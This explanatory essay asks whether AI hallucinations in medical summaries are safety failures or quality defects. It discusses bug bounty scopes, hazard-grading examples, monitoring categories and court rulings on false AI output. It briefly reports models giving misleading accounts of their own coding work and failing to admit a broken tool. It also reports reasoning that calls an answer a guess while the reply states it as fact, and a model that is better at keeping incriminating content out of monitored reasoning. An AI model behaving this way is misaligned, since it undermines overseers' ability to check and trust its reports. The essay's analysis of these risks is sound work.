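Leaving hallucinations out of a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report flaws, is weak evidence that a company considers them harmless quality defects. In 2023, Google put hallucinations out of scope and sent people to a separate channel for complaints about content. Its dedicated AI programme, launched in October 2025 with rewards of up to $30,000, does not cover them either, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. SecurityWeek quotes Google as saying that a reward programme is not "the right format for addressing content-related issues". But the same programme also excludes jailbreaks (prompts that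 get around a model's refusals) and alignment problems, which few people would call mere quality defects.

OpenAI (2026) opened a bounty program specifically for safety in March 2026. Hallucinations are not on its list of eligible flaws, but the company may pay for unlisted flaws that create a direct path to user harm and have a specific fix. A single wrong date in a summary would not qualify, but a repeatable fault that records relatives' allergies as the patient's own might, especially if one change to the prompt fixes it.

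Bounties work best for flaws that are easy to reproduce. For example, OpenAI accepts an attack that hijacks a user's AI agent only if it works at least half the time. The false allergy in the earlier example appeared in 10 of 50 runs, so it would fail a similar test, even though a fault that occurs that often could affect thousands of patients.

Google's 2023 exclusion also applied to false content that people generate in their "own session", where the reader is often the person it could mislead. In a hospital, a doctor who reads a false summary could give a patient the wrong drug, so the person harmed may not be the reader.

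### The case for calling it a safety failure

A false statement can injure someone who had no chance to check it. Patients rarely see the summaries their doctors rely on, and an unconscious patient cannot correct one. Doctors could check the summaries, but most doctors in Biro's simulation missed the planted errors. Hospitals already treat giving a patient the wrong drug as a safety event, however rarely it happens. It would be odd to make an exception for misleading chart entries written by software.

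People who consult a chatbot without a doctor have even less protection. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a lawsuit alleging that inaccurate medical advice from ChatGPT led a Florida pastor to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in an artery of the lungs. The allegation is unproven, but an average error rate would not reveal this kind of injury.

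Survey evidence seems to show wide concern among professionals. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* reports a survey of 70 clinicians in which 91.8% had encountered medical hallucinations and 84.7% considered them capable of harming patients. The second figure is much weaker than it sounds. Elsewhere, the paper gives the respondents' ratings of the impact of the hallucinations they had met:

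| Impact | Respondents |
|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 9 |
| 2 (low) | 22 |
| 3 (moderate) | 21 |
| 4 (high) | 5 |
| 5 (very high) | 2 |

Of these 59 people, 50 (84.7%) gave a rating of 2 or more, so the headline figure seems to include 22 people who thought the impact was low. Only seven (12%) rated it high or very high. On whether AI tools directly affected patients' health, 21 people said yes, 15 said no, and the other 38 were uncertain or took no clear position.

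Many of the 75 respondents were not clinicians; 23 were physicians, 29 were medical researchers and 15 were data scientists or analysts. They had mostly encountered hallucinations in literature reviews (38 mentions) and seldom in summaries of patients' records (4). The survey also dates from late 2024, when models were weaker. It shows that people who use these tools for medical work often notice errors, but it is weak evidence of how often patients are hurt.

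The same paper defines a "medical hallucination" as a false or unsupported output that could alter a clinical decision, so every medical hallucination is at least a potential safety problem. The drawback is that somebody has to judge the possible harm of an output before counting it.

### Where AI companies report it

OpenAI has categorized hallucinations differently at different times. When it launched its Safety Evaluations Hub, a public page of test results, it included hallucination rates among the safety measures that inform its decisions about releasing models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*. The GPT-6 Astra system card covers hallucinations in a short separate section, outside the sections on model safety and alignment. The card opens with seven points about the safety of the launch, none of which concerns factual errors.

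OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, instead lists an "internal hallucination benchmark" in its table of alignment results, with rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This benchmark may not measure factual errors. The post also describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation", which tests whether a model makes misleading claims about what it can do, and reports that Astra is three times less likely than Sol to do so. The benchmark and the evaluation are probably the same test, because the ratio of 12.2 to 4.2 is 2.9.

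If so, a model would fail if, for example, it claimed to have access to a patient's X-rays when it did not. That would help explain why OpenAI's rate is so far below the one Artificial Analysis measured with questions about the world. The Stanford researchers quoted by Fortune complained that the system card barely describes the test, so it is hard to be sure. The published rate had also gone back up from 2% to 4.2% by the day after the launch, when Fortune's article appeared.

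OpenAI treats a model's false statements as an alignment problem when they concern the model's own work. In a test where the search tool is broken and the model should admit it, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to do so ten times as often as Astra. In another test, on coding tasks, Sol gave misleading accounts of what it had done four times as often as Astra. OpenAI is concerned because a model that misrepresents its work is harder for people to supervise, and because such behaviour may indicate a general tendency to put finishing the task ahead of safety.

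The division between factual errors and misleading claims about the model's own work is hard to apply to a medical summary. Suppose a search of a patient's record fails and the model writes "No known allergies". The sentence may be false about the patient, and it also misleadingly implies that the model read the patient's allergy list. A monitoring team that counted it under only one heading would miss the other problem.

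*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, groups tests for hallucinations with tests of honesty, such as whether the model resists a false premise. Honesty here includes expressing the right amount of uncertainty and not guessing when confidence is low. By this standard, a confident guess is a failure even if it is correct.

### Grading each error by the harm it could do

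In a hazard analysis, engineers who design cars or medical devices list the ways a product can fail and consider how often each would happen, how likely someone is to notice it in time, and how bad the result would be. They don't have to classify each failure as either a safety failure or a quality defect. The invented figures below apply this approach to 10,000 hospital summaries.

| Error | Summaries with the error | Errors nobody notices | Chance that an unnoticed error causes serious injury | Expected serious injuries |
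|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented taxi ride | 200 | 180 | 0% | 0 |
| False penicillin allergy | 20 | 14 | 2% | 0.28 |
| Doubled dose of a heart drug | 10 | 0.5 | 20% | 0.10 |

A doubled dose that reaches a patient is ten times as dangerous as a false allergy, but doubled doses cause fewer injuries because the pharmacy's software checks each dose against the prescription. The hospital would prevent the most injuries by reducing false allergies. It could leave errors about taxi rides to ordinary quality control, although they are by far the most common.

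The right label also depends on how people use the text. If the hospital introduced the tool in a department without the pharmacy check, all ten doubled doses could reach patients and cause about two serious injuries instead of 0.1. The risk would be 20 times as high with the same model and error rate.

Grading errors this way seems better than giving all hallucinations one label, but the inputs are hard to obtain. CREOLA's severity grades and the harm ratings in Stanford's discharge pilot show that doctors can grade errors, but not that they will agree. In *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, seven experts rated models' errors from no risk to catastrophic. On a scale from 0 to 1, their agreement was only 0.35 on the level of risk and 0.27 on the type of error.

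Judging errors by expected injuries can also make a rare disaster look unimportant. An error that kills one patient per million summaries would add 0.01 deaths to the table. A hospital could therefore add a rule that sends any potentially fatal error to the safety team, whatever its expected number of injuries.

Even after grading an error, the hospital has to decide who monitors it. The six categories of monitoring in the NIST survey by Rao and colleagues do not settle this. None of them is called safety, and the same false allergy could fall under any of them:

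| Category | What it asks | How a false allergy might fit |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | The error rate has risen since an update |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | A search server failed and the model guessed |
| Human factors | Are outputs clear and of high quality? | The doctor cannot tell where the allergy came from |
| Security | Can the system resist attack and misuse? | Someone planted the allergy in a document |
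| Compliance | Does the system follow laws and rules? | The supplier has to report the injury |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system benefit people broadly? | Thousands of patients get a less suitable antibiotic |

Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. This becomes dangerous in practice if a hospital gives each category to a different team and every team assumes that another is dealing with the allergy. One workshop participant did not know where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to a security flaw. Another was unclear on the plan after someone detects an anomaly. Naming one person to follow each serious hazard across all the teams would address both complaints.

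### Will better models remove the problem?

Whether hallucinations are classed as safety failures or quality defects would hardly matter if they were about to disappear. Models have improved a great deal. In *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 87.6% to more than 97% when the prompt asked it to reason step by step, and today's best models are much stronger than that one. But the AA-Omniscience results show that a newer model can guess more often than the one it replaces, so an update doesn't guarantee progress.

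The errors that remain may also be harder to notice. In the same paper, physicians attributed 64% to 72% of the remaining hallucinations to faulty reasoning about causes or the order of events, not to missing knowledge. For example, a summary might list two real drugs and a real rash but attribute the rash to the wrong drug, and a doctor skimming the record would see nothing that looked invented.

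The total number of errors also depends on how much people use a system. Suppose the share of summaries with an error falls from 2% to 0.2% while the number of summaries grows from 10,000 to 100,000. Both cases produce 200 faulty summaries. If reviewers catch 35% of them at first but only 10% once errors become rare, the number they miss rises from 130 to 180.

Someone who favours the quality label could fairly reply that each patient is much safer, because the chance that a summary contains an uncaught error has fallen from 1.3% to 0.18%. Both calculations are right. The lower rate is a good reason for a doctor to use the new model, but the hospital still has 180 errors to find.

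### Does the model misreport its own uncertainty?

Some hallucinations show no sign of doubt in either the model's private reasoning or its reply. In others, the reasoning describes an answer as a guess but the reply presents it as established, as Anthropic found in some training episodes with Claude Opus 5. A patient given the wrong drug is harmed equally either way, but misreported uncertainty is a stronger reason to involve a safety team because it can defeat the checks that a hospital relies on.

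Suppose a hospital sends a statement in a model's draft to a human reviewer only if the model flags it as uncertain. The old model flags 60 of every 100 errors, so 40 go unreviewed. A new model makes errors at the same rate but flags only 20 of every 100, so 80 go unreviewed. A chart of the error rate would show no change, even though twice as many errors now go unreviewed.

The evidence on whether this problem is improving is mixed. Astra did much better than Sol at admitting that its search tool was broken. But OpenAI also found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. That finding comes largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, so it may not apply to ordinary medical questions. Even so, a hospital that searches a model's reasoning for admissions of guessing should test whether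 the search still works after each update.

### Can the reader check?

A reader needs a source, enough time, and enough knowledge to catch a false statement. A lawyer checking a citation usually has all three. A busy doctor may lack the time, and a patient who asks a chatbot about chest pain may have none of them. The same kind of error could therefore be a minor defect in the lawyer's draft but a danger to the patient.

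A warning such as "AI can make mistakes" does little for a reader who cannot check the output. It may still matter legally, because courts disagree about how far a provider can rely on warnings.

### How courts have described the provider's duty

Courts ask whether the provider was at fault, whose statement it was, and whether anyone suffered a legally recognised loss, so they do not have to classify ungrounded content as a safety failure or a quality defect. Cai argues in *Navigating the ghosts in the machine* that courts increasingly expect providers to manage the risk of hallucination, and that an important question is whether providers must eliminate errors or only take reasonable steps against them. Courts have answered this question differently in two rulings from China, one from the United States and one from Germany.

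| Court | False statement | Result | Provider's duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou Internet Court, China | A university had a campus that does not exist | Claim dismissed | Take reasonable steps to improve accuracy and warn users |
| Nanjing Intermediate People's Court, China | False information that damaged a person's reputation | Provider liable | Answer for harmful content, but without strict liability |
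| Superior Court of Gwinnett County, Georgia, US | A lawsuit accused a radio host of embezzlement | Judgment for OpenAI | Take reasonable care, including by warning users |
| Munich Regional Court, Germany | Two publishers had links to scams | Temporary order against Google | Answer for AI overviews as its own statements |

The Hangzhou case began in June 2025, when a chatbot invented a university campus. When the user corrected it, the chatbot maintained its answer and promised to pay 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong. The user sued for the money, but the court dismissed the claim in a ruling reported in January 2026. It held that an AI system is not a legal person and that the chatbot's promise did not bind the company.

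The court also classified the chatbot as a service, not a product. Under strict product liability, a company can be liable for a defect even if it was careful. For a service, the user has to prove that the provider was at fault and that the error caused actual harm, as Sixth Tone explains. The provider argued that it had met its duty of care (CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”*). The court agreed, citing the provider's warnings and its safeguards against hallucination. Ivy Liang, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, describes the Chinese approach as strict about illegal content and transparency but pragmatic about accuracy.

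The Nanjing court reached the opposite result in an appeal reported in June 2026. MLex's *Nanjing appeal court holds China AI provider liable for hallucinated defamation* (2026) describes the ruling as a clear signal that providers are accountable for harmful content, though the court did not impose strict liability. The ruling probably concerns the case in OECD's *Chinese Courts Rule Against AI Platforms for Defamation and Copyright Infringement* (2026), in which a court ordered an apology after an AI feature run by the search company Baidu falsely stated that a lawyer had a criminal conviction.

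In the American case, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. Cai recounts that ChatGPT falsely claimed the complaint accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation and lost in May 2025. The Georgia court held that a reader in Riehl's position could not reasonably have taken the output as fact, partly because of OpenAI's warnings. It also found that Walters had shown neither that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care nor that he suffered any loss.

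The Munich court was much stricter in its ruling of 28 May 2026 on Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. German courts have long held search engines liable for other people's content only after someone notifies them of an obvious violation. According to Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, the court decided that this protection does not extend to AI Overviews, because they combine sources into new statements that may not appear in any of those sources. The court also saw no practical need for the protection, since people can navigate the web with ordinary links.

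Google argued that users were responsible for checking the results (The Decoder, *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). The court rejected this, noting that the overview read as a complete answer and carried no visible warning. Google faces fines of up to €250,000 for each violation of the order, PPC Land reports. According to a University of Technology Sydney commentary, the ruling undermines the defence that a hallucination is just a technical bug (UTS, 2026).

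Google said it would appeal and that the "overwhelming majority" of its overviews are accurate (Security Management). The accuracy claim is a reasonable defence of the product's average quality, but it doesn't address the two publishers' complaint about particular false statements.

The outcomes are consistent with a distinction between statements the reader could check and statements the reader could not. In Hangzhou and Georgia, the person who received the false statement had good reason to doubt it, and the claimant could not show a loss. In Nanjing and Munich, the statements could mislead people about someone who had not used the AI system. Four cases under different laws, none involving a physical injury, are a poor basis for predicting how a court would treat a made-up allergy.

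More court rulings on false AI output are coming. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that a US court refused in July 2026 to dismiss the activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit against Google, though the decision does not make Google liable. OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026) describes a Hamburg ruling against the operator of Grok over the chatbot's false claim that an association received government money.

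Where liability depends on fault, monitoring records can help a provider show that it took reasonable care. Liang advises companies to keep incident logs and old versions of their warnings for this reason. Similarly, IAPP concludes from recent opinions of China's Supreme People's Court that a company's safeguards and technical records matter well before any dispute. The same records could count against a company that knew about a recurring error and did nothing, so calling the error a quality defect would give the company little protection.

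The organisation that deploys a chatbot can be liable for what it says, as can the company that built the model. In May 2026 a higher court in Hamm, Germany, held a medical practice responsible for false claims its website chatbot made to consumers, rejecting the argument that the chatbot was a third party (DLA Piper, *The emerging common law of chatbots*, 2026). The practice can appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. Until that court rules, a German hospital should not assume that only the supplier is liable for what the hospital's website chatbot tells patients.
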